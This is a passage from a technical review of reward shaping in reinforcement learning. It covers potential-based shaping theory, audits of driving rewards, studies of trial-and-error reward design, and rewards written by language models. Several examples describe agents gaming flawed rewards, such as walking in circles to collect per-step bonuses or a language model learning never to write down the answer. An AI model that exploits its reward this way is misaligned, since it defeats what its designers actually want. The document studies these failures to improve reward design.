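*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) summarises work that supports the same conclusion. For agents that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise act at random, learning speed depends on how optimistic the initial estimates are compared with the potential.

Designers can't easily set a neural network's initial estimates, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from these potentials adds 0.01 to the reward at every ordinary step, without changing which states the designer prefers. But the end states must keep a potential of 0, so the last step earns an extra 1. This makes every way of ending the episode look attractive at first, including bad ones.

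Discounting can also make the shaping rewards from a good potential misleading for a while. With γ = 0.99, a step from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104, although the agent has moved to a better state. The agent has to learn from later rewards that the step was worthwhile. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies smoothly gives some small improvements a negative reward, or some small setbacks a positive one.

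A hint might also be wrong only some of the time, for example if a language model supplied it. In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick trained agents on two navigation tasks with a potential-like hint that led along the edges of the map. They reversed the sign of the hint on a random share of the steps, so that it favoured bad moves over good ones. With 10% of the hints reversed, an agent with a table of Q-values took about twice as long to learn, but its training became unstable only when the share passed about 35%. For agents with neural networks, training became unstable above 10% for DQN, 20% for SAC and 30% for PPO. Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and SAC may have done worse than PPO because they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so they also reuse the wrong hints.

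Part of this tolerance follows from the theorem. If the designer reverses a random share e of the hints, the average hint is 1 − 2e times the original, which still has the potential-based form. Reversing 10% of the hints leaves the agent with 80% of the original hint on average, plus some noise, while reversing 40% leaves it with 20% and much more noise. The experiment is not a clean test of the theorem, though, because the goal in the simpler of the two tasks had a potential of 28 instead of 0, so the agent kept some reward for ending the episode there.

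The theorem applies to agents that use neural networks as well as those that use tables, because it concerns the problem rather than the learner. Wiewiora's proof, however, covers only tables. When a network corrects its estimate for one state, it also changes its estimates for similar states, so it may unlearn a bad hint quickly in some places and spread it in others. The network also has to learn the difference between the true values and the potential, and a badly chosen potential can make that difference harder to learn than the values themselves. Bahrpeyma concludes that there is currently much more theory about when shaping is safe than about when it helps.

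### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the hint as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe as long as the program uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 0.03 when the agent enters it, and the designer raises this to 0.05 while the agent is standing there. On leaving, the agent should still lose 0.03. The terms then cancel as before, and the whole episode contributes only minus the potential of the first state at the start.

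The proof shows that an agent can settle on a policy even if the potentials never stop changing. Some researchers had assumed that the reward had to stop changing first. The proof also shows that a changing potential does more than a choice of initial Q-values, because those values are set before the later changes are known. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result when it uses a model that can interpret images to keep improving a potential throughout training.

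Stored experience makes it harder to keep the potentials consistent. Bahrpeyma describes two ways to handle a step that the agent took a thousand updates ago. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, each version of the reward by itself leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but the agent is learning from a series of slightly different rewards. The theorems don't cover how well a neural network learns under these changes.

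### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

Bonuses for exploring are usually not potential-based, so they can lead an agent to watch a screen of random images instead of solving a maze. Forbes and colleagues convert them with a simple method called potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts them all from its reward. Without discounting, bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to a final deduction of 0.6.

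At any point in the episode, the bonuses still to come cancel with the part of the final deduction that offsets them. Only the deduction for bonuses already received remains, and the agent's next action can't change it. This argument requires that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition. The main exceptions are bonuses for reaching states in which the agent has many options, since these can depend on what the agent does later.

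The method deliberately waits until the end of the episode to subtract the bonuses. Because of this delay, the agent is slow to learn that the bonuses add nothing to its total reward, and in the meantime they encourage it to explore. In two small grid environments, this method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases it also sped up training. One drawback is that the agent may at first learn to avoid states near the end of an episode. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step, so that the expected amount subtracted at the end is zero. They also describe a more general version that subtracts each bonus according to a schedule, which can start well before the end.

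Discounting can make the correction for a bonus very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 received a hundred steps before the end requires a final deduction of 0.82, because later rewards count for less. After a thousand steps, the deduction would be almost 7,000, which could easily disrupt training. Bahrpeyma reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, training with corrections of this kind did no better than training without bonuses. A later method from the same group kept the benefit of the bonuses. It adjusts them whenever they would change which action is best according to the agent's own value estimates, so its guarantee of leaving the best behaviour unchanged depends on how training turns out.

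Forbes and colleagues recount that researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, one of those researchers and new co-authors proved that the method guarantees the best choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions could still be worse under the original reward.

### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko show that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if the potentials change over time. But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach.

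Grześ discusses a game in which two agents receive the same reward. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose between two actions and receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Always taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky branch and matching. Untrained agents match only half the time, so the risky branch pays 0 on average and they are likely to settle for 9. A potential that makes the risky branch look better at first could keep them there long enough to learn to match. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work in which shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium, but a badly chosen potential could also lead them to a worse one.

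Here too, the potential must be reset to 0 at the end to avoid adding equilibria. If the designer instead leaves the outcome worth −10 with a high enough potential, deliberately choosing different actions becomes a new equilibrium.

### When designers use other rewards

Despite the guarantee, many designers, including those of OpenAI Five, use shaping rewards that don't have the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests rewards written by language models, including penalties for making no progress, and notes that these carry no guarantee. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can make the agent prefer a route that passes the milestone to a better one that doesn't.

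Designers sometimes don't want the guarantee, because they don't trust R. *medR* (2026) designs rewards for medical treatment, where the basic reward depends on whether the patient survives. Leaving the best policy unchanged makes sense only if that reward already describes ideal care. The method therefore uses potentials to measure changes in the patient's health, and lets those measurements influence which treatment is best.

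The repaired penalty is also wrong when ammunition costs money, because an agent loses 0.40 per game whether it fires five rounds or thirty. A designer who has to pay for the rounds should instead penalize the agent for every round fired and include that penalty in R.

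## How designers choose rewards and where they go wrong

A designer who wants to measure designer bias, or to avoid it with a potential-based reward, must first write down R and F separately. Designers rarely do this in research on autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 used shaping and that two more arguably did.

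They examined ten of the papers in detail. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine. Eight of the ten used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or used a method known to leave the best policy unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one discussed the drawbacks, noting that its car did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle.

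Mixing R and F also makes results hard to interpret. If a trained car often crashes, the reward may favour risky driving, or the car may not have learned to maximise it. Most of the eight papers reported other measures instead of the return, so readers can't tell how much of the problem came from the designer's bias and how much from incomplete learning.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested the rewards by comparing two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

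One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car and 2 if the whole car is in the wrong lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long, and the car drifts into the other lane at 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres. Its return is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

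A parked car gets 0 and a car that completes the route gets 1,003, so an agent that can drive safely still gets more reward by driving. But an agent that crashes on every trip also gets more by setting off than by staying parked, because it keeps the reward for the distance it covered before the crash.

The two rewards that passed this test turned out to be lenient in another way. Suppose a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

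G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of these two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gives a return of −1 for staying parked until time runs out, 0.8 for a successful crossing, and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 110 metres. For the other reward, the break-even rate is one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is still 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

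The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of roughly 2 million, instead of 0.00002, to require even that teenager's level of safety, about 2,000 km per collision. A penalty that large could keep an untrained car from ever learning to drive, just as the penalty for missed shots can make an untrained agent stop firing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a policy that already drives reasonably well or a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. In the second approach, the reduced penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward is the true one.

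### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their most recent reward this way.

Trial and error catches obvious failures, which may be why the driving papers contain no failure like the boat circling in a lagoon. But it can also fit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of the grid in which Singh and colleagues' simulated animal has to drink before it can eat. The final objective is the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and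 thirsty or not. Excluding obviously wrong choices left 5,196 reward functions. The researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each one at each setting of the algorithm and ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores on the final objective.

The rankings under different discount factors were barely related, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

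Changing γ can also change which policy is best for a given reward, so these differences may combine bias with slow learning. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, yet the correlation between results at the two learning rates was only 0.11. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since ten runs can't reliably rank thousands of rewards with similar scores. For the reward in the example, however, the researchers confirmed the difference with 1,000 more runs.

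They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the final objective, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues had found that the same reward worked very poorly with Q-learning on their version of the task. So a designer who finds that shaping helps one algorithm can't assume it will help another.

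### Judging each step by itself

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, over half of them PhD students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the final objective alone, but 97% of participants added shaping.

The researchers tested for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them, or 68%, had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms for one that scored 1,031. But the participants' job was to find a reward and algorithm that worked well together, and the researchers did not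 use the participants' own algorithms in this test. The chosen rewards often worked badly with other algorithms, but they may still have been good choices for the agents the participants were training.

The other main result is stronger evidence of designer bias. The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so slow learning could not affect the result. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but when they were in opposite corners, 53% failed to do so.

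Participants went wrong mainly because they scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave it 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking of states looks sensible.

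A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout on the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the animal walks there without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps, and walks back hungry and thirsty:

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

The trip takes 28 steps. If the animal spends them drinking, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 and never eats.

Eighty-three percent of participants reasoned about states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Van Roy calls this mistake conflating reward and value.

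### What these studies say about large projects

The percentages from the grid study don't show how often large projects go wrong. Designers on a project such as OpenAI Five have months instead of an hour, and they can watch the win rate, so they would soon notice an agent that had stopped trying to win. But large projects use rewards with many more terms, and each training run costs so much that designers can compare only a few versions. The study shows that experience with reinforcement learning is not enough to prevent these errors, even when the reward has only four numbers.

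The driving audit covers only rewards from published research and excludes those that companies use in their own cars. It measures what the rewards favour, not how often the trained cars crashed. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for many of the papers. These assumptions could shift the distances per collision, but they hardly affect a comparison as lopsided as 501 against 0.

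### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write code for a reward function from a description of the task. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that a description in ordinary language can express what people want better than hand-written numbers, and that language models bring useful common sense. In Eureka, an early system of this kind, a language model proposes many rewards, the system trains agents on them, and the model uses the results to write better ones.

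Eureka automates trial and error, but the instructions given to its language model can lead to the same mistakes. *RDA* (2026), which compares a newer system with Eureka, includes the prompt it used for Eureka with GPT-5. The prompt tells the model to reward continuous progress, scale each part of the reward to between 0 and 1, and add a large one-time reward for success. The scaling limits how much reward each part can give per step but not in total, so a term worth 0.5 per step adds up to 100 over 200 steps.

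*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, accumulating this reward, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In other cases the model misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

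The table shows average success rates over ten runs on four of the tasks. For the revised rewards, Haiku received the results of short training runs and a list of common mistakes.

| Task | No shaping | Haiku's first reward | Haiku's revised reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (large grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
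| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most when the agent had to complete several steps in order. On the last two tasks, no shaped reward did better on average than the original one. On the first task, success depended almost entirely on which reward Haiku wrote. Success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across ten agents trained on the same reward, compared with 47.5 across ten different rewards.

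Stronger models did better when the prompt fully described the environment and listed the common mistakes. The first rewards from Claude Opus 5 led to 91.1% success on the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's led to 99.5% and 62.7%. Revision raised Opus 5 to 99.9% on both tasks, but none of the changes across the three models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The misread action numbers disappeared. These success rates still reflect both bias in the rewards and incomplete learning, because the researchers, unlike Booth and colleagues, did not calculate the best policy for each reward.

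Automated search can also produce a reward similar to the ammunition fine. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 50 rewards that such a search found for training a language model to solve maths problems. Three of them led to scores far below the baseline. One was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, so it subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and added a point otherwise. The model learned never to write down the answer while working it out, and it got only 5.5% of the problems right.

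Most of these systems still rely on people to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) proposes a system that derives its own performance measures from a written description of the task. This saves work but removes an independent check. A mistake in interpreting the description can make the reward and the measure of success wrong in the same way.

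### Comparing the reward with preferences

A designer can check a reward before training by asking whether it ranks outcomes the way people do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

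In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Because the score counts every pair equally, a reward can score well and still get the most important comparison wrong, so a designer should also look at which pairs disagree.

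Designers can find a bias by comparing gambles that they would miss by comparing single games. In the shooting game, a win with all forty rounds wasted still earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 under the ammunition fine, and no loss earns more than 0, so every win ranks above every loss, as it should. But suppose the designer compares a 60% chance of winning with twenty wasted rounds to a 50% chance with none. Under the fine, the expected returns are 0.40 and 0.50, so the second option ranks higher, which is wrong if only winning matters. The designer can find this error without having thought of shooting at a wall.

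Potential-based shaping does not affect the score as long as the compared options start from the same situations. In one study, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water grid. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The researchers based the "expert" ranking on the true objective, so the study shows how useful the score is when the ranking is reliable.

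In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with rewards from the six people who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. Both groups could see the return of each example landing, so the single score seems to have helped beyond what the returns showed. However, the groups were very small, and even the people with the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

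### Keeping two scores during training

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the agent learn. The designer can then adjust the second by trial and error without changing what counts as success. The designer can also test this second reward with another algorithm or in a harder layout, where many of the experts' rewards failed.

Knox suggests plotting the true return and the shaped return side by side during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the shaping is probably rewarding the wrong behaviour. If both stay flat, the agent is not learning from either. The plot can't reveal a tactic that the agent never tries.

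When an agent behaves oddly in an episode, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing that episode's return with the return of a version changed only enough to remove the odd behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour.

Automatic warnings need more care because they can lead a language model to make a reward worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a program that warned the language model writing the reward whenever the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. In the corridor task, success was 71% with this warning and 100% without it, with only three runs each. The warning probably led the model to rewrite rewards that were already working. In simulated running tasks, which had no definition of success, the program recorded a success rate of zero, so the warning appeared after every round and the model removed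 useful parts of the reward. Longer test runs may help. In the corridor task, extending them from 500 to 800 episodes raised final success from 40% to 100%, again with three runs each.

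## Speeding up learning without changing the objective

Designers can use what they know about a task to choose the experience the agent learns from, the order of its tasks, or its starting policy, without putting that knowledge into the reward. As long as the agent trains on R alone, the designer bias is zero, but the designer's beliefs can still affect which policy the agent ends up with. Designers can also keep a shaping reward but fade it out during training, or let the training program reduce its weight when it does harm.

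### Learning from failed attempts

A shot that lands a metre to the left of the opponent would have been a hit if the opponent had stood a metre to the left. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use this idea to learn from failures. Their method suits agents that face many possible goals, such as moving a box to any point on a table. The agent receives the current goal as part of its input, and training repeats four steps:

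1. The program picks a goal, and the agent tries to reach it.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt with the goal and the rewards. If the agent never reached the goal, every reward is −1.
3. The program stores the same steps again with a different goal, which in the simplest version is the state where the attempt ended. It recalculates the rewards for this goal, so the attempt now ends in success.
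4. The agent learns from a random sample of the stored steps.

The new goal changes only the rewards, since the same actions would have moved the box in the same way whatever the agent's goal. The method needs an algorithm, such as DQN, that can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight replay on a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and has n steps to turn a random pattern into a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, far too many for an exploration bonus to help, and the agent will almost never reach the target by chance. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50. An attempt that ends in the wrong pattern is still an example of how to reach that pattern, and the network can generalise from many such examples to targets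 it has never reached.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 for every step on which the object was not at the target. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, failed at all three. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight replay, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, although lifting also required starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

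The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with one based on the distance between the object and the target. They tried several formulas, rescaled the distances, and added a term for moving the gripper towards the object. The agent didn't solve any of the three tasks with any of these rewards, with or without hindsight replay.

They suggest two reasons. One is that the shaped reward measures something quite different from success. Their best formula was minus the squared distance. If the distance is in metres, bringing the box from 30 cm to 10 cm away raises this reward by 0.08 per step, but bringing it from 10 cm to 7 cm, the threshold for success in pushing, raises it by only 0.005. The other reason is that an agent that can't yet control the box often pushes it the wrong way and loses reward. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all, much as the untrained agent in the shooting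 game stops firing.

The failure seems to be more a problem of learning than of designer bias, because the best policy under the squared-distance reward should also bring the box to the target. The test also puts shaping at a greater disadvantage than the usual R + F would, since the distance reward replaced the sparse reward instead of adding to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that successful shaped rewards for such tasks are usually more complicated than theirs.

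Hindsight replay can mislead an agent when outcomes depend partly on chance. If an action sends the puck to A or B with equal probability, the program substitutes A as the goal only in attempts where the puck reached A, so in those stored steps the action looks certain to work. Steps stored with their original goals only partly correct this. The method also needs goals that the agent can reach by accident and learn something from. In a maze from *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), an agent using hindsight replay reached the goal in only one of five runs. The method is even harder to apply to a lost shooting game, because there is no obvious alternative goal that would turn the loss into a win.

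### Easier tasks first

In a curriculum, the agent practises on easier versions of a task before the real one. The reward can stay the same throughout, as it did when the Generals.io agents began training with their bases close together. The designer has to know which versions are easier, but not how to play them well.

A curriculum can work where denser rewards fail. When Prakash and Buvanesh added easier examples to the training set, their language model eventually learned the hard path-tracing task it had never solved. They used the same algorithm and rewarded only correct answers.

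An agent trained on an easy version of a task may learn something that holds only in that version. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids to take and defend penalty kicks. When the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned to kick only from there. When the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the start of training, the kicker did not learn to kick. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems.

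### Equally matched opponents

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the difficulty. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Starting from random play, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no knowledge of the games except their rules. Its only reward was the game's result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

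AlphaZero's opponent in chess, the champion program Stockfish, evaluated positions using human-designed features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had also discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself. Training took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 years of work for a single chip.

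A win-or-lose result is most informative when both outcomes are about equally likely. Suppose a new tactic doubles the agent's odds of winning. Against an equal opponent, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, and it needs about 70 games with the tactic and 70 without to detect the difference at two standard errors. Against an opponent it beats once in a thousand games, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and it needs about 12,000 games of each kind. An opponent it almost always beats is no more useful. When the agent plays a copy of itself, its chance of winning stays at 50% as both improve.

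AlphaZero also had frequent feedback that was not a reward. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and judge positions. It then trained the network to predict both the result of the game and the outcome of the search. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, the error for each position was

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v the network's prediction of it, π(a) the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) the probability the network gave to that move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network gets a useful correction at every move, even though the reward comes only at the end. This depends on being able to simulate the game exactly, which is easy for chess but not for most robots.

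Training against an equal opponent doesn't help if neither agent can win. An untrained humanoid almost never gets the ball past a defender, however bad the defender is, so Bansal and colleagues first had to teach basic movements with a temporary shaping reward. They also found that when agents trained only against the opponent's latest version, one could get ahead early and the other could not recover. Drawing opponents from earlier versions worked better. In humanoid sumo, agents that always faced the latest version won an average of 25% of their games against agents trained in other ways, while those that faced versions from the most recent half of training won 63%.

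Self-play can lead to tactics that nobody thought to reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek and observed six successive phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, which led seekers to use ramps to get over obstacles.

Self-play trains an agent to beat copies of itself, which is not quite the same objective as beating any opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) demonstrates the difference with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that Wu developed through self-play. Agents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it. This weakness isn't designer bias, because no designer's belief about good play caused it, but removing shaping rewards would not have prevented it.

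### A better starting point

A designer can also start with a policy that already plays reasonably well, often one trained to imitate people. Pretrained language models similarly solve many problems often enough to learn from a reward for the final answer. If an agent keeps a table of value estimates, the designer can build prior knowledge into the initial values.

Imitation doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make some tactics very hard to find. Suppose the 20 shots at the wall help only if the agent fires all of them, and the agent learned from players who almost never shoot at walls. If it fires each shot with a probability of 1%, the chance of 20 in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰.

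*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so the original AlphaGo learned from databases of human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play. AlphaZero overtook an early version of AlphaGo after eight hours of training. The programs differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the human games had held AlphaGo back.

Another way to use knowledge of a game is to have the network make extra predictions. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point on the board at the end, what the score will be, and how the opponent will reply. Errors in these predictions help train the network, but correct predictions earn no reward. Wu explains that this helps with credit assignment. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the error in predicted ownership is concentrated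 in that corner.

In KataGo training runs of about two days, leaving out the ownership and score predictions multiplied the training needed to reach the same strength by about 1.65. Leaving out the prediction of the opponent's reply multiplied it by about 1.30. With these predictions and other improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a program similar to AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

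In the shooting game, the designer could train the network to predict where the opponent will be three seconds later. This would encourage the network to learn that the opponent backs away when bullets hit the wall. A poorly chosen prediction can waste some of the network's capacity, but it can't make a bad tactic more rewarding.

However, Wu also rewarded KataGo for winning by a larger margin, to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. At the setting used for most of the main run, finishing 19 points above the expected score on a full-size board was worth as much as ten percentage points of winning probability. Rewarding the margin introduces a bias if the designer cares only about winning, but here the margin was partly an objective in its own right.

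### Fading out the shaping reward

For their humanoids, Bansal and colleagues used a shaping reward early in training and then phased it out. The reward at each step was

α · F + (1 − α) · R

where R is the result of the contest, which comes only at the end, and F covers basics such as staying upright and moving towards the ball. The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0, typically over the first 10% to 15% of training. Without F, the agents did not learn at all.

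Agents trained this way clearly beat agents that kept the shaping reward permanently. With permanent shaping, sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring. This may be because a humanoid earned 5 per step for staying upright and 1,000 for winning, so before discounting and other terms, 200 steps of standing were worth as much as a win. In the penalty contest, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

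Once F is removed, the best policy for the training reward is the best policy for R. But the agent starts this stage with the habits it learned from F, and changes them only if it tries something better. Suppose a penalty for using ammunition taught it not to shoot at walls, and the penalty is then removed. If every shot slightly raises the chance of winning, occasional random shots increase its average reward and the agent gradually learns to fire more. If shooting at a wall helps only after 20 shots, a few random ones achieve nothing, and the agent is no better off than if it had learned from players who never shoot at walls.

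The agent's value estimates may also be out of date. They still include the old penalty for shooting at walls, and the agent has to shoot at walls again to correct them. Many programs reduce random exploration as training goes on, so the agent is less likely to do this if the penalty fades late. The resulting loss in performance comes from incomplete learning rather than the designer's bias, but further training may not remove it.

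A shaped reward can create what Trott and colleagues call stable local optima, where a policy close to one tends to return to it as training continues. In their maze, a reward for getting closer to the goal trapped the agent in a corridor that didn't lead there. To prevent this, they have the agent make two attempts from the same start. A failed attempt earns a higher reward if it ends near the goal and far from where the other attempt ended, so two attempts that end in the same dead end earn less. The attempt that ends closer to the goal is usually used for learning only if it reaches the goal or ends near the other one. The agent found the goal in all five runs with this method, and never with the simple distance reward. The shaping doesn't have to be phased out on a schedule, because successful attempts earn only the original reward of 1.

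### Learning how much to trust a hint

Fading treats good and bad hints alike. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, instead let the program learn a weight for each hint. The agent trains on

R + z(s, a) · F(s, a)

where the weight z can differ between states and actions. The program alternates between two levels. On the lower level, it improves the policy on the weighted reward. On the upper level, it measures how well the new policy does on R, estimates how different weights would have changed the policy, and adjusts them in the direction that would have raised the return on R. If a smaller ammunition fine leads to more wins, the weight on the fine falls.

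Hu and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. With a helpful shaping reward, the weights rose from 1 to as much as 1.8. The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it brought the pole closer to upright. Ordinary shaping and the 2015 method for converting rewards into a potential-based form both did poorly throughout. In the version of the task with continuous actions, two of Hu and colleagues' three algorithms reached about 180 steps and the other reached 130. These algorithms had learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for bringing the pole closer to upright into a reward.

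The program learned even faster with a single weight for the whole task in these tests, because the hint was either always right or always wrong. It did worse with a single weight when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for the other. More flexible weights help only when the quality of the hint varies, and otherwise give the program more to learn.

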